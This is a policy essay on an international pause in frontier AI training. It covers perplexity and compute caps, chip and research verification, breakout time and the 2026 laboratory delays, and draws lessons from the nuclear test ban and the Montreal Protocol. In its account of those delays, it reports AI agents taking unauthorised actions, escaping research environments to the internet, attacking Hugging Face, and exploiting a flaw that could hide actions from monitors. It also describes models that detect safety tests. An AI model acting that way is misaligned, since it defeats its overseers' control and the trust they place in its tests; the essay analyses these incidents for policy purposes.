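In an essay of 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed perplexity as one basis for the common limits OpenAI wants. Developers would not cross these limits until they could monitor AI better.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a test text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To find the log-perplexity, an evaluator takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really did come next, averages these over the text and reverses the sign. For a text of *N* tokens:

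log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*(actual token, given the tokens before it)

Perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, so perplexity limits that allow more capable models over time would fall.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the figures OpenAI released with the proposal. On the company's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.8 showed what OpenAI calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 (a perplexity of about 2, compared with 2.7 for GPT-3.5, assuming natural logarithms). He doesn't know what they will be and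 admits OpenAI may not be testing for them.

This is a good argument for a limit that doesn't require anyone to guess the danger in advance. Perplexity is also more practical than capability tests because engineers can watch it fall during training, so they could stop a run at the limit instead of discovering afterwards that they had passed it.

Pachocki lists four problems, which Mint's *Explained* sets out:

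- Developers use different test texts and different training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress after pre-training. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its score.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable. Near that floor, small gains in perplexity will mean larger gains in ability.

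His third problem is already visible in OpenAI's own data. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although almost three years separated them. A limit slightly stricter than GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

Comparing scores between laboratories is an easier problem to solve. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also says the scores aren't directly comparable. One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead gives 0.2 for both. A neutral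 body could score models this way on a secret text that no laboratory had trained on.

The body would still have to verify that it was testing the right model, since a laboratory near the limit could hand over a weaker version. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal does not define the safety milestone or how to measure it. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. Until someone defines that successor, a laboratory could claim to have built it whenever it wanted to continue.

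### How better methods erode a compute cap

How long a compute cap stays effective depends on how fast engineers learn to get more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a training run at the cap could achieve after two years what would have taken 9 times as much compute when the parties signed. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the figure would be 36 times.

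At the threefold rate, a training run at MIRI's upper limit would match DeepSeek-R1, which used four times as much compute, in about 15 months. R1 came out in January 2025, so if the trend has held, a laboratory could already match it without exceeding the cap. Matching a run 500 times the cap, as Astra's may have been, would take about five and a half years starting from today's methods, or about three and a half at the sixfold rate. A fixed cap would probably stop being effective before a ten-year pause ended.

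These rates are very uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, is the source of the threefold figure. It estimates that the necessary compute halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Over two years, that range implies a gain of 3 to 28 times. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold by itself, which equals roughly two years of average progress.

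AI that does research could push the rate above the historical range. A pause could also push it below that range, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments and some of the best gains might appear only in runs above the legal limit. Negotiators can't know in advance which effect will be stronger, so the agreement should let the parties change the cap without renegotiating everything else.

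The most direct remedy is to lower the cap on a schedule. To cancel out threefold annual progress, MIRI's upper limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 10²³ FLOP after two years, and to 10²², the level below which the draft imposes no restrictions, after a little over four. The largest permitted private cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to about two after two years, or to less than one at the sixfold rate. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous. Monitoring those would mean inspecting people's homes, which they regard as morally undesirable even if it worked.

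This is their main reason for restricting research, which would slow the erosion at its source. The hardwired plan would instead reduce the stock of chips that could benefit from better methods. A pause could also require laboratories to stay under both a perplexity limit and a compute cap, so neither would have to be perfect. The perplexity limit would catch better pre-training that the compute cap missed, and the compute cap could cover the later training that perplexity misses. A METR employee whom thezvi quotes, writing in a personal capacity, thinks perplexity is a better guide than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

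### What inspectors could check today

Inspectors could begin with large data centres. Fithian et al. estimate that going far beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion, and with cooling they would draw roughly 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can see the buildings that house them and the power lines.

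Counting chips is harder because they are small and easy to resell. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods, which could be ready in about a year, for checking whether chips are still where they should be, whether the buyer is legitimate, and whether anyone is using them for a prohibited purpose. For example, a trusted server can limit where a chip could be by timing the chip's reply to a coded message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The method fails if someone copies the chip's secret key, and an unplugged chip can't reply.

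Avellar and Grunewald wrote with American export controls in mind, so they expect the Commerce Department's export bureau, among others, to carry out the checks. Beijing would not accept that in a treaty. They also suggest using accredited outside auditors, which would be easier to adapt to a treaty.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know how the chips are being used. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group can answer a user's question. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between small groups of chips. They could also rerun a random sample of declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If 1% of a site's jobs were false, 24 random checks would have about a 21% chance of finding at least one, which was enough to remove the temptation to cheat in the earlier worked example. With 300 checks,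 the chance would be 95%.

Re-running jobs without exposing a laboratory's secrets requires equipment that both sides trust, and that equipment isn't ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, but note that some of the technology still has to be built or tested against attack. Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI says in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States lacks the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped. Fithian is more hopeful, but also expects the tools to take some time to become reliable.

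The disagreement is partly about the standard of proof. Inspectors living at the largest known data centres could probably detect a run on Astra's scale with today's methods, but nobody could now give Washington comparable confidence about every chip in China. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want the American government to speed up work on verification so that parties that distrust each other can reach agreements.

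*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) studies eight verification proposals. Its introductory summary, *Is a pause enforceable*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training is too small to police. Distributed training could raise that point by joining small clusters over the internet. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model this way on machines on three continents, most of them with eight H100s each. The run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would have required approval under the MIRI draft, but each machine was small enough to be exempt from the draft's rule on private chips.

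Five hidden clusters of 16 H100s could reach MIRI's upper limit in about a year if they worked together without much loss of speed. Reproducing a run of Astra's size in the same time would take about 2,500 such clusters. The gap between the cap and the dangerous level of compute is therefore a safety margin. A low cap prevents more research, but a cheater has to exceed it by much more before becoming a threat.

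Research is the hardest activity to check because people can carry ideas across borders in their heads. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which they think makes checking easier. Intelligence agencies could notice if many of them disappeared from public work, and inspectors could interview the rest. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds a way to look for research done by AI. Software would scan users' prompts and the models' responses and tool use, and flag forbidden work.

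Such scanning would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant computers, because running a model takes relatively few chips. It would also expose ordinary users' private conversations and companies' secrets, unless the software ran locally and reported only suspected violations. Even then, it could not detect research in a secret data centre. The research rules can slow the erosion of a pause's compute cap, but the pause should not depend on everyone obeying them.

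### Leaving time to respond, and ending the pause

Detecting a violation helps only if the other parties have time to act on it. *AI breakout time* proposes that negotiators start from the time a cheating party would need to gain a dangerous lead, and choose limits that keep that time long enough for the others to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked this way. Its limits on centrifuges and uranium were meant to ensure that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

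Even while every country obeys a pause, the time they would have to respond to a secret breakout can shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement holds only while each country can still answer a secret advance. If both sides keep building data centres, a breakout becomes faster even though the models stay the same. Suppose a secret project would need 12 months to pass the frozen frontier on the first day of the pause. If the chips available to it doubled and its methods improved threefold each year, it would need only two months after one year and ten days after two. With no new chips and methods improving by 50% each year, it would still need more than five months after two years.

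This is a reason to stop producing training chips, as the hardwired plan does. Scher and colleagues chose to keep AI chips, mainly so that people could continue using safe models. They concede that decommissioning the chips and their supply chain might increase the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more.

The parties should agree on how to respond to a breach before one happens, and the response should fit within the breakout time. If a breakout takes two months, a committee that meets every three months is too slow. A late report might lead to an extra inspection. If a party hid chips, the others might suspend its trade benefits within days. A training run above the limit would release the other parties from their own restrictions unless it stopped at once.

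Growing computing power also makes it dangerous to end a pause abruptly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that faces some risk each month it holds a powerful model. Computing power grows during a pause, so the laboratory catches up afterwards and spends less time at the more dangerous levels. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 to the accumulated risk during the pause and removes 0.201 later. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the total, because the model the laboratory holds by then is more dangerous.

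The exact month depends on the scenario's assumptions. The benefit of an early pause also depends on the assumption that the risk of each advance grows only in proportion to its speed. If moving twice as fast were more than twice as dangerous, rapid catch-up could cancel the benefit. The parties could reduce this danger by raising the compute limit in steps and holding each step for a minimum time.

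Negotiators should also decide how to use the computing power that a pause leaves idle. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* identifies two main uses, selling access to existing models and safety research. Selling access would reduce the companies' losses, but safety research could make the world safer when the pause ends, so an agreement might require that a fixed share go to it.

### Can anyone certify that a model is safe?

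Coordinated pausing, Amodei's checkpoints and OpenAI's limits all require someone to judge whether a model is safe enough to continue. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to do this reliably. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". A government that has approved a model may also find it harder to stop it later.

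Recent experience supports them. According to 80,000 Hours, testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Pachocki himself expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well as models get better at detecting tests.

Passing a safety test may be weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all new models are dangerous, that safe models always pass, and that dangerous models pass only when they recognise the test, which happens half the time. Out of 100 models, 50 safe ones and 25 dangerous ones would pass, so a model certified for passing would still have a one-in-three chance of being dangerous. Every model that failed would be dangerous. More tests would help only if a model that recognised one did not usually recognise the others.

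Supporters of testing can reply that a failure should therefore stop a model, while a pass should only let it be considered for the next step. Amodei wants evidence of specific properties, which is easier to provide than proof of general safety. He would also use the extra time to improve testing and study what happens inside models, which could make the certificates more informative. Without any approval process, companies would certify their own models, as they do now.

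The reply is persuasive about adding testing to a fixed limit, but not about replacing the limit with testing. Officials can enforce a compute cap without predicting how a model will behave. AI Futures Project thinks a well-run system based on risk assessment would be ideal, but that its subjective judgements make it less robust to government incompetence or malice. Anthropic's record also suggests that companies would press for narrow government powers. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the only bill the company's lobbyists have promoted would have let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm.

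Even a fixed limit only postpones the question of whether the next models would be safe. The parties will face it when they consider raising the limit, and the MIRI draft makes an answer a condition of ending the halt. Drafters can at least settle in advance what happens if the experts disagree. If the limit stays in place until the experts are satisfied, the laboratories have to show that the next models would be safe. If it expires on a set date, the people who are worried have to argue for extending it, with whatever evidence the laboratories have let them see.

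## Ordering the steps from one company's delay to a treaty

Washington and Beijing are more likely to work up to a ten-year pause in smaller steps than to begin with one, because neither has ever checked what the other's laboratories are training. First, one company would delay a training run and its rivals would match the delay. Meanwhile, the two governments would adopt a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step such as a hotline that helps rivals understand each other better without limiting what they build. They would then try a short pause together before committing to a long one.

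Any of these steps could do some good by itself, but a step brings a treaty closer only if it provides evidence needed for the next one.

| Step | What it must show before the next is worth taking | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays | An outsider confirms that the company stopped work it would otherwise have done | Several delays, but no published confirmation of this kind |
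| Rivals match the delay | They stop comparable work for a comparable time, and nobody gains much ground | No announced match |
| States adopt a confidence-building measure | Each reports an incident it would rather hide, and the other finds the report accurate | Agreement in principle on an incident channel |
| Short reciprocal pause | Each side can tell that the other has stopped, and both resume under the agreed rule | Neither government has proposed one |
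| Treaty | Inspectors can find cheating early enough for the others to respond | None |

Companies and governments can work on the first three steps at the same time. The short pause depends on all three, because each government would need to get facts quickly from its own laboratories and have some reason to believe what the other government reports.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes instead that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and negotiate afterwards. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American laboratories would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead would allow without China's cooperation. Working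 through the steps slowly could therefore use up the time they were meant to save. But if the United States had already stopped, Beijing could gain by dragging out the talks. A first pause with a fixed end date, renewed only if the talks made progress, would reduce that incentive.

### The laboratories' delays in 2026

OpenAI announced the first major delay on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two causes, its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning (the stage after pre-training in which a model learns from attempting tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run of this kind for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's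 *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller runs and work on products continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research".

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Its one precise figure is for the new monitoring, which takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing, but OpenAI would have paid for that even without a pause. A rival deciding whether to match the delay would mainly want to know how much later the next model would arrive. OpenAI did not say. On 1 September, four days after restarting the large run, it announced that Astra would be available soon.

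Anthropic disclosed its own pause at about the same time. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning. These criteria were the closest any of the 2026 delays came to a stated condition for resuming, though Anthropic itself decided when a team had met them.

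OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It was shorter than the first but broader, covering the company's internal use of its frontier models as well as their training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It has not quantified how far the pause set it back against competitors.

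OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, its account of the repairs and the restart, on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. A competitor that had stopped in sympathy and waited for that account before restarting would have stayed idle three times as long as OpenAI. Outside confirmation was also incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

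Anthropic's delay in November was the only one that did not follow an incident at the company itself. Amodei announced on 30 November that pre-training of the next model would start in January instead of November, at least six weeks later than planned. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, that more than 100 other employees are following, and that the company has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, though it had announced two other new models on 9 November.

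The financial cost of Anthropic's delay is again hard to see. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have contributed, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. The rise makes the delay less convincing as a sacrifice, but it is also mildly encouraging, because a rival's directors could not easily argue that investors would punish their company for doing the same.

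The six-week delay may slow AI development by much less than six weeks, because research continues in the meantime and better methods can make up for much of the lost time. In Lifland's model, it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The 14-day wait has a larger effect in his model. It applies to each AI model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If the wait stayed in force throughout the period in which AI took over AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates depend heavily on Lifland's assumptions, but they suggest that negotiators should ask how much a delay slows research as well as how long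 it lasts.

None of the announcements indicates that one company slowed down because another had. OpenAI attributed its pauses to its own incidents and Astra's abilities, and Anthropic attributed its summer pause to its own incidents. When Amodei announced the November delay, OpenAI responded within hours by proposing shared limits, but it did not offer to delay anything itself. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released new GPT-6.2 models on 17 and 23 November, and that neither company had announced a general halt. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers do not appear to have announced matching delays either. Only a few days have passed since Amodei's essay, so another company could still match the delay, but none matched the earlier pauses before they ended.

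A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thinks safety problems had already delayed OpenAI by about as long in the autumn. If so, the two companies may have ended up roughly level by accident. Neither could count on that happening again, and 11 days without reinforcement learning are hard to compare with six weeks without pre-training.

A delay would set everyone back less if rivals deliberately matched it. If all the American laboratories waited six weeks and the Chinese developers did not, the American lead (rarely more than 6 to 12 months, by Amodei's estimate) would shrink by an eighth to a quarter, but no American company would lose ground to another. A company could make its next delay easier to match by announcing the start and end dates, naming the work that would stop, and letting an embedded evaluator confirm the stop and the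 restart. To limit the antitrust risk, each rival would have to respond to the announcement independently.

### What an incident channel can build towards

The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September belongs to the third step. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) emphasises that the channel has no means of verification or enforcement. It treats confidence-building measures mainly as an alternative to arms control, for which it argues there is little support since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February.

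The Cold War record shows that such measures can last, and that officials with a trusted way to send messages find unplanned uses for it. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and the Americans used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea reduced the risk of clashes between the two navies. In 1987 the governments added permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 extended their work to cyber crises. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

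None of this stopped the arms race. The Soviet Union had roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads when the hotline opened and about 40,000 in 1986. Governments can also abandon voluntary measures easily. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks points out that even such a departure can give other countries a useful early warning.

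An AI incident channel would give officials practice at getting facts out of laboratories quickly. They would have many cases to work with, since The Tribune reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, and a similar definition could later serve as a trigger for a pause. After a year of accurate reports, each government would have some evidence that the other reports embarrassing facts truthfully.

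That evidence would not show that a government was complying with a pause. The government could promptly report every escaped agent while one of its laboratories secretly trained a much more powerful model. Technical talks on verification would therefore still be necessary, and the channel is a reason to start them.

### How the nuclear test ban took five years

The nuclear test ban went through almost every step in the table, though not in that order. In the 1950s, radioactive fallout from hydrogen bomb tests led to worldwide demands for a ban. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one, so the US government dismissed the announcement as propaganda.

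That summer, scientists from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts. They discussed whether compliance with a ban could be verified and left their governments to decide whether to adopt one. After seven weeks they agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. The stations would detect sound waves, tremors and radio signals, and collect radioactive debris. The scientists expected the network to detect most explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. If the instruments could not distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, inspectors would visit the site.

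The agreement had an immediate political effect. On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations if the Soviet Union did the same. Britain made a similar offer, and the three governments opened talks in Geneva on 31 October. All three hurried to finish their tests in the weeks before the talks, and the Soviet Union, which had resumed testing in September, set off two more bombs in the first days of November. Announcing a start date for an AI pause could cause a similar rush, with laboratories starting their largest training runs early.

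The technical agreement soon came under strain. In January 1959 the Americans presented data from their latest underground tests suggesting that the network would fail to distinguish far more explosions from earthquakes than the experts had thought. American scientists then calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge cavern could reduce its signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet delegates suspected that the Americans were inventing reasons to avoid a ban. The two sides also disagreed about how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory. At one stage the Americans asked for about 20 a year, while the Soviets, who regarded inspectors as likely spies, would accept no more than three.

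Meanwhile the moratorium continued without inspectors, and soon without a fixed end date. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to announce it first. France, which had no part in the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. During the moratorium, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory secretly ran 35 experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, which the government decided were too small to count as tests.

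The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A programme of that size must have taken months to prepare, while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

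This moratorium did not restrict preparations to resume testing, require notice before resuming, or include an agreed response if a party resumed. Better detection would not have saved it, because nobody is known to have carried out a full-scale test in secret while it lasted, and the whole world could detect the Soviet tests that ended it. An AI pause could fail in the same way if one side assembled chips and data for a huge run while the talks continued, then openly started the run on the day it withdrew.

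In 1963 the governments reached a treaty by limiting it to nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect with its own instruments from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests because they still could not agree on inspections, of which Washington now wanted seven a year and Moscow offered three. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in less than two weeks in July, and the treaty took effect in October. The hotline agreement, signed in June, may have improved relations before these final talks, but it was not the source of the treaty's terms, since Washington and London had already proposed a limited ban the previous summer.

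The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end testing. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. A pause that covered only training runs in large, visible data centres would probably have a similar result. The participating governments could check compliance fairly soon, but research would move to the activities the pause left out.

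For a first reciprocal pause, Washington and Beijing could borrow the narrow scope of the 1963 treaty and fix the weaknesses of the moratorium. They might stop the largest training runs at a list of declared sites for 90 days, with observers present from the first day. The agreement would forbid setting up new runs during the pause and require 30 days' notice from a government that wanted to leave early. It would expire automatically, so either government could then resume without breaking a promise. Before it expired, the experts would meet to report on what the observers had been unable to check.

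### The Montreal Protocol and the companies that changed sides

Unlike the test ban, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted products that an industry sold for profit, as an AI pause would. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

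Du Pont, the largest producer, promised in the mid-1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harming health by depleting ozone. Du Pont and the rest of the industry then resisted most regulation for about ten years. In September 1986 the American industry's lobbying group changed its position and accepted an international limit on growth. American companies feared that Congress would otherwise restrict them but not their European competitors. Du Pont also thought it could bring substitutes to market in about five years, but they would be more expensive than CFCs, so customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere.

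Du Pont still did not think its own condition had been met. Three senators reminded the company of its promise in early 1988, and on 4 March its chairman replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, an international panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and later that month Du Pont announced that it would phase out production. Amodei's promise that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe it could not build AI safely resembles Du Pont's. Du Pont took about 13 years to act on its promise, and did so only after outside scientists had published a finding that its directors could not easily dispute.

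Two rules in the Montreal Protocol kept the first countries to join from being at a disadvantage. It would take effect only once at least 11 states, accounting for at least two thirds of the world's CFC consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Within a year of that date, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later some products that contained them. A country that stayed out to attract CFC factories would therefore lose much of its export market. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

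The entry rule would need adjusting for AI. Suppose the United States had 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and everyone else 10%. A two-thirds rule would let the pause take effect without China, which the United States would not want. A threshold just above 85% would require both great powers without giving any smaller country a veto. The trade rule could apply to AI chips and rented computing, so that a developer who moved to a country outside the pause would struggle to get either.

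The first version of the Montreal Protocol required members only to halve CFC use by the end of the century. But it allowed them to tighten the limits on the listed chemicals by a vote, without ratifying a new treaty each time. In 1990 they used this power to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. A compute cap that has to fall as training methods improve would need a similar rule.

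### How well the comparisons fit AI

AI moves much faster than either case. Five years passed between the Conference of Experts and the test-ban treaty, and 13 between the first warning about CFCs and the Protocol. ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026. But neither case suggests that the work itself has to take that long. The experts took seven weeks, and the final test-ban talks took less than two. Most of the rest of the time went on disputes about inspections and on waiting for leaders to want an agreement. Experts could start on the technical questions about AI now, so that a text is ready if leaders change their minds after a serious incident.

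Secret violations would be harder to detect under an AI pause than under the bans on atmospheric nuclear tests and CFCs. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is easy to detect, and hidden CFC production leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and others later traced much of it to eastern China, where the authorities then took action. A training run releases nothing that identifies it, and a data centre's power use and heat look much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or serving an old one. Underground nuclear tests posed a similar problem, which negotiators failed to solve in 1963.

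Commercial value also weakens the Montreal comparison. CFCs brought in only about 2% of Du Pont's revenue, and the company hoped to sell the substitutes. Frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no substitute that would grow as fast. The fear of rules that bind only some competitors does carry over to AI. If the new Congress seems likely to restrict American laboratories, they will have a strong reason to ask for a limit that also applies in China.

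### Signs that the sequence is failing

A series of small steps can continue for years without leading to a treaty, so the parties should decide early what would count as failure. Several warning signs have already appeared, though none proves bad faith.

- **Forbidden work continues under another name.** A laboratory could describe a new training run as an update, much as Los Alamos decided that its smallest nuclear experiments were not tests. Evaluators should look at the total computing used for development, which ought to fall during a real pause.
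- **Delays coincide with ordinary gaps in the schedule.** Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one set of models and would spend the six weeks on their later training anyway. The Soviet announcement of March 1958 raised the same suspicion. METR, which already works inside Anthropic, could settle the question by comparing the delay with the company's earlier plans, if Anthropic let it see and describe them.
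- **Promises shrink when companies carry them out.** thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but argues that neither has given them the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. If companies retreat that far from a promise about access, negotiators should expect at least as much trouble with a promise to stop training.
- **Every delay follows a company's own problems.** Pauses after incidents are worthwhile, but a laboratory that pauses only to repair its own systems will resume as soon as it has done so, whatever its rivals are doing. A second step requires at least one company to stop because another has.
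- **Talks never reach limits on development.** War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. The Geneva talks on nuclear testing ran to more than 300 meetings between 1958 and early 1962 without producing a ban. If Washington and Beijing spend 2027 discussing hotlines and military AI and never exchange a draft limit on training, the laboratories will have no joint pause to prepare for.

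## Giving the public a say

If the United States and China exchange a draft limit on AI training, each government will also have to get any resulting agreement accepted at home. Most of the people affected by the decision on whether to pause have had no part in discussing it.

### Who speaks for the public now

Elected presidents and prime ministers have the strongest claim to speak for the public, but they disagree. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. That same day, the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls, as Aguirre notes.

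Some American legislators want more than their president does. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) went further and told Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

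Campaigners marched in London in November against the risk of human extinction from AI, and AI lab employees have appealed to Washington without going through their employers, but nobody elected either group. The employees know a great deal about the technology, but they are a small, well-paid group whose interests differ from those of, say, a truck driver. Their bosses have even less standing with the public. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

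About four in five people live outside the United States and China, and hardly any of them have a frontier laboratory in their country. A nurse in Lagos could lose her hospital's records to an AI agent that escaped from a company in San Francisco, yet she can't vote for anyone who would attend a negotiation between Washington and Beijing. Her government can speak at the UN, but it may care more about attracting data centres than about her hospital. She might also oppose a pause if she hoped better models would make up for a shortage of doctors, so nobody can claim to speak for people like her without asking them.

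### Putnam's two-level game

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with a foreign government and also need approval from people at home, who may include legislators, ministries, companies and voters. Putnam called the set of agreements that could win this approval a country's "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal that both will ratify only if their win-sets overlap.

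The voting rule can affect whether a deal is possible. Suppose each of 100 senators has a longest pause they would accept, and these limits are spread evenly between zero and 24 months. A majority would approve a pause of just under 12 months, but two-thirds would approve nothing longer than about eight. If Beijing thought that only a pause of at least nine months justified letting inspectors in, a deal could pass by majority vote but not under the two-thirds rule.

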